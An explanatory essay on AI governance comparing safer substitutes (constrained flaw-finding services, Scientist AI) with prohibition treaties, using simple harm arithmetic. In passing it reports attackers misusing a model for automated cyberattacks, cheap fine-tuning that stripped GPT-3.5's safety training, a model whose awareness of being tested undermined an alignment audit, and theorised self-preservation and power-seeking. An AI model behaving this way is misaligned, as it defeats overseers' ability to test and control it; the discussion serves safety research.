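# Meeting demand for AI with safer substitutes instead of bans

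## What it means to meet demand for AI with a safer substitute

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about AI systems that many people want and that a few could use to cause serious damage, such as current systems that find security flaws in software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that new models abruptly raised discoveries of real flaws in some critical software by over 1,000%. A bank or a hospital wants such a model so that its engineers can repair the flaws before criminals, who want the same list, use them to break in. According to the agenda, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, has reported that attackers misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025.

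A legislature could ban models of this kind. A developer could sell one to anybody who pays, or publish it for download. The developer could instead sell a constrained service that scans only code the customer can prove it owns, describes each flaw and proposes a repair, refuses to write an attack, and keeps a record of every request. A ban would leave the bank with unrepaired flaws and might not reach a criminal group in another country. Unrestricted release would equip both. The constrained service would help the bank and frustrate the criminals if its restrictions hold and it finds flaws well enough for the bank to prefer it. Its supporters also hope that customers who get what they want from a restricted product will have less reason to seek out a riskier one or pay someone to build it.

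### The terms

In this debate, a *substitute* is a product that meets much of the demand for a dangerous one at lower risk. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) wrote about "low-risk substitutes", using low-emission technologies as their model. They reasoned that governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and so bring the safer one forward. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), proposes the same approach for synthetic biology and AI.

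*Prohibition* is a legal ban, backed by penalties, on making, selling or using something. Bans differ in which of these acts they cover. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) mentions US cities that barred their police from using facial recognition. Such a ban does not stop companies from developing the technology.

*Harm reduction* is a term from public health for policy that accepts that some risky behaviour will continue and tries to make it less harmful. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter in a US report on tobacco, stresses that the term describes an assumption and a goal. Theory usually cannot settle in advance whether a given policy will actually reduce total harm. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* defines the term more politically. It counts the damage from drug laws among the harms to reduce, and it opposes making people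 give up drugs as a condition of support.

Use of a product can fall without a fall in the harm it causes. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) compares two US data series on cocaine. The number of people who reported using it in household surveys fell sharply, while the number of emergency-room cases that mentioned it rose sharply. Fewer than 4% of the past year's users had sought emergency help over drugs, so harm could increase among a small group while a much larger group of lighter users quit. Similarly, an AI policy could halve the number of people using flaw-finding models without reducing attacks, if everyone who stopped was a defender.

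A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a wider category, frontier AI, which includes agents and robots built on such models. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A capability that only a few companies can sell this year may therefore be free to download next year, so the dangerous product that a safer substitute is compared with keeps changing.

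An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers make agents by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. *Tool AI* assists people but leaves decisions and actions to them. For example, a program that lists software flaws for an engineer is tool AI, but it becomes an agent if it is given the server password and permission to install its own repairs. *Satisf-AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an argument by the essayist Gwern that economic incentives favour removing people from decisions. Companies that start by selling safe tools may therefore face customer demand for agents.

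### Three sources of demand

People who use AI mostly want results, which *Satisf-AI* sorts into new inventions and insights, completed tasks, and help with decisions. The post proposes supplying as much of this as possible with narrow, simple systems, so that fewer people have a reason to want a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. It is more hopeful about inventions and tasks than about decisions, where competition may still reward sophisticated agents. The post supports this with reasoning but no data.

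Companies and states often want an advantage over a rival. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) describe how news media, the technology sector and US government bodies frame AI as a race between nations, and warn that such competition may encourage developers to underinvest in safety. A safer product on general sale does little for a buyer seeking an advantage. If every army can buy the same restricted system, none gains a lead by owning it. A state that wants to break into foreign networks also has no use for a service that won't write attacks.

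Developers want the next system. Whittlestone and Clarke describe a loop in which the firms with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and research talent, use them to build the most effective products, and gain still more of the market. Sales of a restricted product can also drive this loop. According to the Singapore Consensus, revenues from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. Developers now also use AI systems internally to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, a use that doesn't depend on customers.

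The constrained flaw-finder might therefore satisfy the bank completely without changing demand from a military intelligence agency or from the laboratory that is training a more powerful model. High sales of a safer product are evidence about what users want, but they do not show that states or laboratories want riskier systems any less.

### Counting the harm

The Institute of Medicine borrows a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm is the harmfulness of each use times the intensity of use per user times the number of users. A safer product makes each use less harmful, but it can also lead people to use more and attract more users. Counting individual uses makes it easier to see when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

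Let h be the average harm of one use of the dangerous product, and s the average harm of one use of the substitute. The ratio s/h is the *relative harm*. Let d be the *replacement share*, the share of the substitute's use that takes the place of the dangerous product; the rest is new use. Each use of the substitute then adds harm s and removes, on average, harm d·h. The change in total harm per use is

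s − d·h

so harm falls only if d exceeds s/h. If the substitute is a tenth as harmful as the original, more than one use in ten has to be a replacement. If it is half as harmful, more than one in two.

Sales also affect which systems get built next. Let b be the change in future risk that each sale causes, in the same units as h. b is positive if the revenue funds riskier systems and negative if satisfied demand discourages people from building them. The change per use becomes s + b − d·h. The table applies this to 1,000 uses of a substitute, with h = 1 and d = 0.4, so 400 uses replace dangerous ones and 600 are new.

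| Substitute | Harm and risk added | Harm avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1, b = 0 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| s = 0.5, b = 0 | 500 | 400 | +100 |
| s = 0.1, b = 0.35 | 450 | 400 | +50 |

Users can't tell the product in the last row from the one in the first, but its effect on future systems turns a reduction of 300 into an increase of 50. If b were −0.1, the same 1,000 uses would lower the total by 400. Researchers may be able to estimate s and d by studying customers, but b depends mainly on what developers, their investors and rival states do next.

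For some products the threshold for d is very low. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling estimate that 14 to 25 former smokers would need to take up snus, a Swedish oral tobacco, before the harm to them cancelled out the benefit of one smoker's switch. By that estimate, harm falls as long as d is above a threshold that lies between 1/26 and 1/15, or roughly 4% to 7%.

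Making a product less harmful can also change how people use it. The Institute of Medicine notes that a less harmful product can lead more people to start, fewer to stop, and more of those who stopped to return. Low-tar and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke and raised average daily consumption. The effect is milder with cars. Drivers of safer cars speed more, but most research finds that deaths and injuries still fall. One study found that air bags cut fatalities by 13.8% to 26.1%, although deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Similarly, a firm that trusts a restricted AI system might give it work that it would never have given an unrestricted one, and all of that work would be new use.

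*Leakage*, the passing of a controlled product to people whom the seller meant to exclude, should be counted in s. Suppose one in five uses of the product with s = 0.1 is by such people, and they do as much harm with it as they would with the dangerous version. Then s is actually 0.28, and 1,000 uses lower total harm by 120 instead of 300.

A ban needs a different sum. Suppose it ends a share c of dangerous use, and that the use which survives does harm h′ each time. The ban multiplies total harm by

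(1 − c)·h′/h

With c = 0.6, four in ten uses remain. Harm then falls by 20% if h′ is twice h, stays the same if h′ is 2.5 times h, and rises by 20% if h′ is three times h.

Drug policy gives reasons to expect both a high h′ and a high c. The Institute of Medicine writes that strict enforcement can cause overdose deaths because buyers in an illegal market do not know how pure a drug is. The corresponding worry in AI is *displacement*, in which demand moves to another product, seller or place after access is closed. A person who loses a monitored service may turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. But prohibition also keeps illegal drugs far more expensive than they would be if they were produced and sold legally, according to a Scientific American article about fentanyl. The Institute of Medicine accepts that tough bans may even minimise total harm, since high prices and limited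 access hold down use.

These sums are all less exact than they look. Caulkins and Reuter observe that no common unit covers both battered children and burglaries, and a sexual deepfake and a disabled hospital network are no easier to add together. Averages are also a poor guide where a single use could kill a great many people, which is a major part of the case for prohibition. The sums also leave out benefits. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that most people would not count the pleasures of drug use in its favour. Few would ignore the value of repaired software, so a government might reasonably accept a result of +50 for an AI product and refuse it for a drug. But the Institute of Medicine was less lenient about tobacco, and advised worrying more about wrongly accepting a product as harm-reducing than about wrongly rejecting one.

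### What a constrained and auditable product requires

A low value of s depends on restrictions that stay in force. Shevlane separates controls on use, which determine who may use a system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from retraining the model to remove the restrictions or building a copy without them. Developers can apply both far more easily when they keep the model on their servers and give customers access over the internet. They can then monitor use, block customers who break the rules, cap requests and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

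A developer who publishes the weights gives up nearly all of this. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of the model.

On a hosted service, developers can add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. They can also offer *tiered access*, selling a restricted version to everyone and lifting some restrictions for vetted users, as AI companies already do with some models. Shevlane compares the vetting to the work of laboratories that make DNA to order, which have to screen each request because the same service could supply a vaccine researcher or the maker of a bioweapon.

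Agents need limits on their actions as well as on their answers. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out a principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires and needs explicit authorisation for more. Anthropic isolates its programming agent, Claude Code, from both sensitive files and the network, because an attacker who controls the agent could use access to either one to get around the restriction on the other. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in its active workspace.

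Logs and identity checks let people find out afterwards what happened. A useful log records the instructions an agent received, each tool it used, the settings and the results, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. It will often contain customers' private data, so it also needs protection. When agents act on other people's websites, the agents need to be identified as well as the customers. The companion report recommends that each agent carry credentials showing who authorised it and for what. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically so that a site can tell them from an impostor's.

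Buyers and regulators also need someone other than the seller to test whether the restrictions work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that holds up even against deception, and recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The higher levels may be hard to reach. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on signs that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, meaning how well its behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

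Auditors in this scheme would have deep access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they examine a company's information security, safety decisions and internal use of AI as well as the products it sells. If they audited only the flaw-finding tool that banks can buy, they would miss an unrestricted version that the developer's own staff were using to build the next model.

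## The case for supplying safer substitutes

People who favour substitutes start from what buyers want an AI system to do. The LessWrong post "Satisf-AI" suggests meeting those wants with narrow systems. For inventions, it proposes automating experiments on a massive scale, with simple algorithms choosing the next experiment and human researchers directing the search. For getting tasks done, it proposes that companies redesign jobs so that simple machines can do them, and nobody would need a machine that can learn any job. If demand for a superintelligence fell as a result, safety researchers would gain time.

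Safer substitutes are harder to find for decision-making. For large decisions, the post suggests decision markets, in which people bet on what each option would lead to. For others, it suggests simple rules that anyone can inspect. These would not remove the need for sophisticated agents, so the post also calls for a taboo on building such agents. It acknowledges that narrow systems might become more general as their makers pursue performance, but argues that the extra computing often wouldn't be worth the expense. Recommending films, for example, doesn't require a superintelligence.

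### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, developed this idea more fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes an economy of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Others would develop new services, and developers would use them to train and test a system when a customer wanted something no existing service could do. The collection could keep growing in this way until it covered every task a general agent could do.

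Drexler points out that AI can speed up AI research without a single agent that rewrites itself into ever more capable versions. He was responding to a common picture of superintelligence arising from such an agent. Engineers already automate parts of their own work, and the improvements build up in tools and products spread over many firms. If a bank wants secure software, one AI service could find flaws, a second could write repairs and a third could test them, while an engineer decides what to install. None of these services needs permission to run the bank's servers or a goal that outlasts its task.

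Drexler accepts that advanced services could also help someone build a dangerous agent. His argument gives good reason to think that general capability does not require a general agent. But it can't show that buyers will keep paying for separate services if agents turn out to be more useful, as critics of tool AI predict.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025, wants to build an AI that could be extremely intelligent and still be safe because it would have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one trained with rewards may learn to seek power because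 power helps with almost any goal. Their alternative, Scientist AI, combines a world model that proposes theories to explain observed data with an inference system that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

Researchers could use Scientist AI instead of a dangerous agent to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This should lower the harm from each use, but it may well increase the number of agents in use, because it makes agents fit to deploy. Developers could also use Scientist AI to help them build superintelligent systems more safely.

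*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a white paper that LawZero published in February 2026, breaks agency into three components: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero intends to limit the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible. In this version, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a separate estimator gives the probability that each statement is true. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to run the experiment that would decide between them.

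Most of the training data would be human text, which is full of mistakes and of claims that serve their writers' own ends. LawZero proposes *contextualisation*, which means rewriting the data so that each record shows where a claim came from. A page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat. The truth of the claim is a separate variable, whose probability the system has to estimate from all the other evidence. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. A thousand more pages asserting that the Earth is flat would give the system evidence about their writers but very little about the Earth's shape. Users could then ask whether a claim is true and get the system's estimate, whereas an ordinary language model tends to answer with what a person might have written.

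Training must also satisfy *consequence invariance*, which means that the effects of the system's answers on the world must not influence how developers adjust it. Developers score the system only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They may not reward it for an answer that led to a good result, or even choose between finished versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. Otherwise the system could learn to make the world easier to forecast. As an extreme case, Bengio said in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the world would be much simpler to predict if everyone were dead.

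### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this design into a mathematical argument. The Predictor, their new name for the estimator, receives a question y in a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a broad preference for simple theories and updating on the whole dataset D. Training penalises departures from that target. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the same Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

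A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its use would make the harm more likely than a chosen safety level allows. The theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how far they fall short of the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialisation, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

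The inequality follows almost directly from how C and R are defined. The safety claim depends on both being small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments instead of measurements. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes coordination. A hidden plan would require the Predictor to understate danger on many separate questions, in ways that fit together. If a plan needed 40 such errors, and each had a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident, all 40 would occur together about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. But that figure assumes the errors are independent. A single quirk of the network that lowered every estimate of harm at once could be far more likely.

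Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because the consequences of the answers play no part in training, so no signal guides it towards the rare dangerous Predictors. Training could still drift towards them if danger happened to correlate with something it rewards. The theorem assumes a limit on this drift and does not derive one. Bengio and colleagues do prove that the ideal target satisfies consequence invariance. Their separate argument for accuracy assumes that training gets close to the target on the questions people ask. They specify what the contextualisation software must do but do not supply an algorithm for it.

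Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only hidden goals in one Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile prompts, groups of interacting Predictors, and any agent that developers build around a Predictor. The guarantee also depends on the data, D, so a perfect Predictor might rate a toxic compound as safe if D contains no evidence that it is toxic. According to Bengio, the guarantee requires training from scratch, so a company could not get it by adjusting a language model it already owns.

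LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the theorem, concludes that accuracy and safety do not trade off. Training penalises errors large enough to conceal a plan, so a Predictor should become safer as it becomes more accurate. This claim is about one design at different stages of training, and does not compare that design with what a rival's agent can do.

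### Objections to its safety

Some critics doubt that developers can leave goals out entirely. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter notes that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. Another participant replies that how a system is trained matters more than what it is called. In this view, a system trained for years to raise a company's share price will almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one graded only on its outputs, and not on their effects, might become an agent by accident but is much less likely to. The first commenter agrees that the proposed measures push away from agency but expects them to stop working at superhuman levels of ability.

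A commenter in the same discussion suggests that if agency helps a system achieve things, a system without it may need more computing power to do as well, and the extra computing power may itself encourage agency. The commenter thinks it may take experiments to find out which effect is larger.

Honest answers can be dangerous too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a truthful plan that includes building an agent to do it. Under Bengio's design, the guardrail would estimate the harm from releasing that plan and could withhold it. This helps only to the extent that the Predictor can foresee what readers will do. The summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding back the results.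 It says that preventing this will take security measures and law as well as guardrails.

Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access further. They would allow users to ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents, because a user could get a recipe for LSD by asking what an expert chemist would do to make it. This rule would also block many ordinary questions about customers, voters or business rivals, and people who want answers to them would have to look elsewhere.

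The critique also argues that nobody can work out causes from observation alone without extra assumptions, so a system that never acts will understand less than one that experiments. Bengio replies in the interview that Scientist AI can learn from records of what people and other machines did and what happened next, and that it can also calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty the most. Researchers, or an agent behind a guardrail, would run the experiment.

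Forecasts can also make themselves true. If voters trusted the system enough, whichever candidate it predicted would win might win because of the prediction, so either answer could be accurate. Bengio and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking what would happen if the system released a particular answer, a question with a single correct probability. Where several answers would each come true, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

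Finally, the network might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. In Bengio's design, the generator has to state its reasoning in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each step. A hidden goal would therefore either show up in the explanations or produce the coordinated errors that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution, because some of what the network has learned may not be expressible in words.

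### Why developers might switch

Bengio thinks a safe method would change what companies choose to build. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says they take excessive risks because they are racing one another and do not know how to stay competitive while being strongly assured of safety. Using a method that offered both would be in their commercial interest. Governments hesitate to regulate for fear of handicapping their own firms, and would find it easier once a safe way to build capable systems existed. They would still have to regulate, because some companies would ignore the safe method.

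Bengio accepts that customers want agents. After the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agent from the same Predictor. The Predictor would rate each possible action by how likely it is to achieve the user's goal safely. Bengio believes the same kind of mathematics can cover this agent, although the July 2026 theorem does not.

Bengio thinks training the substitute should cost about as much as training an ordinary model, because only the objective and the format of the data change. But a competitive agent would need about as much computing as the leading commercial systems, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropists when he was interviewed. LawZero (2026) has since announced a donation of computing from Nvidia to train and test the main components at scale. The nonprofit hopes that a small proof of concept will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large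 one. The developers whose incentives Bengio wants to change may therefore have to build the substitute themselves.

### Restricting access without an alternative

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) considers what happens if governments restrict open-weight models and nobody supplies a governed alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses on countries that cannot train their own advanced models. According to a count the paper cites, only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, the specialised chips that AI depends on. A hospital elsewhere can typically run a small model on its own servers or send its data to a foreign company. Restricting open-weight models would remove the first option.

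Gomes compares three policies.

| Policy | Where use goes, according to Gomes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction without governed alternatives | Unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips | Authorities see less of what people do |
| Restriction with governed alternatives, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud | More of it stays in services that auditors can examine | Some users will still evade oversight |
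| Openness with checks in hardware | People run models widely, on chips that verify how they use them | Older chips lack the checks |

Gomes prefers openness with hardware checks. One proposed design, FlexHEG, would enclose each AI chip in tamper-resistant casing and add an extra processor. The chip could then prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below a set amount of computation, without revealing the model. Gomes would begin with signed records of large training runs, measures against unauthorised copying of the most capable models, and regular compliance checks. Governments could abuse such controls to shut down computing they disliked, so Gomes wants several independent parties to approve any enforcement.

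Much of this hardware is still a proposal, and chips already in use would keep running for years without the full checks. Today's secure environments mostly protect work on CPUs, but in one test GPUs ran language models about 12 times faster than these did on average. Gomes therefore considers secure environments practical for small models but not yet for frontier ones.

Direct evidence supports some of the argument. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In an experiment that Gomes cites, researchers undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it further on ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. They did the same to an open-weight model. A ban on downloads would therefore not fix this weakness in closed models that companies let customers retrain.

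The comparison between the three policies is an inference, because Gomes does not measure how much use moves under each one or how much harm follows. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evaded controls on chips, but not how many others gave up. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Their number suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce, but they accumulated while publishing them was generally legal, so they provide little evidence of where people would go after a ban. A survey on employees' use of forbidden AI tools is more relevant, though it covers workplace rules, not laws. Gomes concludes that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but that displacement may offset the gain.

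### What the case depends on

The case for safer substitutes depends on demand surviving a ban. If most people gave up once they lost access, a substitute would have little demand to meet, and a ban alone might achieve as much. Gomes gives good evidence that some demand survives, but no evidence of how much.

A substitute must also replace enough dangerous use to outweigh the harm from the new use it attracts, so the replacement share d must exceed the relative harm s/h. If a system without goals has a very low s, a modest d would be enough. But a biologist who consults Scientist AI about a protein may never have considered using a dangerous agent, and a cautious company that deploys its first agents because it trusts the guardrail increases the total use of agents.

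Finally, the case requires that satisfied users weaken the incentive to build riskier systems, making b, the effect of each sale on future risk, negative. The LessWrong post relies on lower user demand for those systems, while Bengio expects developers to change course when a safe method becomes good business. But he and his colleagues also want Scientist AI to help people build superintelligence more safely. If it did, the substitute could speed up the arrival of more powerful systems, and b would be negative only if their added safety outweighed the risk of having them sooner.

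## The case for prohibition, alone or with permitted alternatives

Supporters of prohibition want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, and do not expect strong sales of safer products to make developers stop pursuing it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

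The signatories have little else in common. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, both signed. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. The signatures show how widely people share the worry, but they are not evidence that a ban would work.

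The Statement does not oppose AI in general. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and Bengio signed it while building his own substitute. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the Statement as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He adds that people can agree on this without agreeing on a particular policy. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign by online video creators, asks only for a global slowdown through international agreements.

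### What a treaty would forbid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in a 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They published a draft treaty to go with it, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's governance team then revised the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They concede that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but make an exception for superintelligence because nobody could undo a mistake. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, so a regulator could not reliably tell which superintelligence was safe to license.

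Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would have to report each run and let inspectors monitor it, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. This limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running models they already had.

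Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not break the limit quickly. But better algorithms could make the limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need monitoring could produce the level of ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

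According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or once other means had failed, they could attack the project's facilities with cyber or military operations. The two drafts differ over who would be in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an agency overseen by 15 states, which would decide most matters by majority vote. Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China. Each would have a veto and use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

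Even these plans permit alternatives. Both drafts make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. In a LessWrong post, MIRI also proposes giving countries that join access to shared computing for socially beneficial work, and paying former AI developers to do safer research. These alternatives are meant to make the ban acceptable to governments and researchers, not to win customers away from a dangerous product on the open market.

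Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, end the US lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest first building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development if governments decide to. People who disagree about whether to halt development could still agree to have the option.

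### When one catastrophe is enough

The formula s − d·h averages harm over many uses, which can mislead about a disaster that only has to happen once. If each of n independent uses has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, then a catastrophe is almost certain over 10,000 uses. If a safer product replaces 90% of that use, the remaining 1,000 uses still carry a 63% chance of catastrophe. A substitute could therefore be a great commercial success and still leave a catastrophe more likely than not.

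| Dangerous uses left | Chance of catastrophe if p is 0.1% | Chance if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |

These figures also assume that the substitute is perfectly safe. If each of the 9,000 uses that moved to it still had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenth of the original risk, the overall chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

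The same arithmetic applies to a ban. If p is 0.1%, a ban that prevented 99% of dangerous use would leave a risk of nearly 10%. Reducing that to 1% would require preventing 99.9%. Scher and colleagues reason about chips in the same way. They think the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, even if those are a small share of the world's stock. A ban would also have to keep working. A 1% annual risk would add up to 26% over 30 years, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades.

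MIRI's researchers think such strict enforcement is possible because it would target developers. Unlike a drug law, which has to reach millions of buyers, a ban on superintelligence has to stop organisations that can assemble thousands of advanced chips. Those chips come from a very narrow supply chain, in which one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the ban, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

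Partial adoption would be much weaker, and MIRI warns that it could leave the most reckless developers in the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Smuggling is also a problem. The network Gomes describes moved at least $160 million worth of chips, enough money to buy about 320 clusters of 16 H100s. Working together at full speed, that many H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. That would break the treaty but would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computation by 2025.

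The case against relying on substitutes depends heavily on p, the risk from each use. If p is one in a million, 10,000 uses carry a 1% risk, and removing 90% of them removes about 90% of the risk. A popular substitute would then be very valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that p is close to one for any superintelligence built with present methods, so they would regard even a single project as too many. But there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate p, and for current systems it varies with the user. People who stay with a dangerous product after a safer one appears may be those most likely to do harm with it.

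Substitutes can also lower p for the uses that remain. If banks use a constrained flaw-finder to repair their software, a criminal with an unrestricted one has fewer flaws to exploit. Scher and colleagues consider this worthwhile but insufficient. They expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems that are still unsecured, and they think some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be far easier to use than to defend against.

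### Closing the gates and building tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes both prohibition and permitted alternatives. He would close what he calls the gates to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and put the industry's effort into tools that people control.

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties. A system has strong *autonomy* if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong *generality* if it handles tasks nobody specifically trained it for. It has strong *intelligence* if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but neither general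 nor autonomous. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three, because such systems could replace people outright and escape human control.

His rules become stricter as a system gains these properties. Several of the rules require a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk of harm is below a set level.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
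|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on major harm, controllability and a permanent off switch |
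| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

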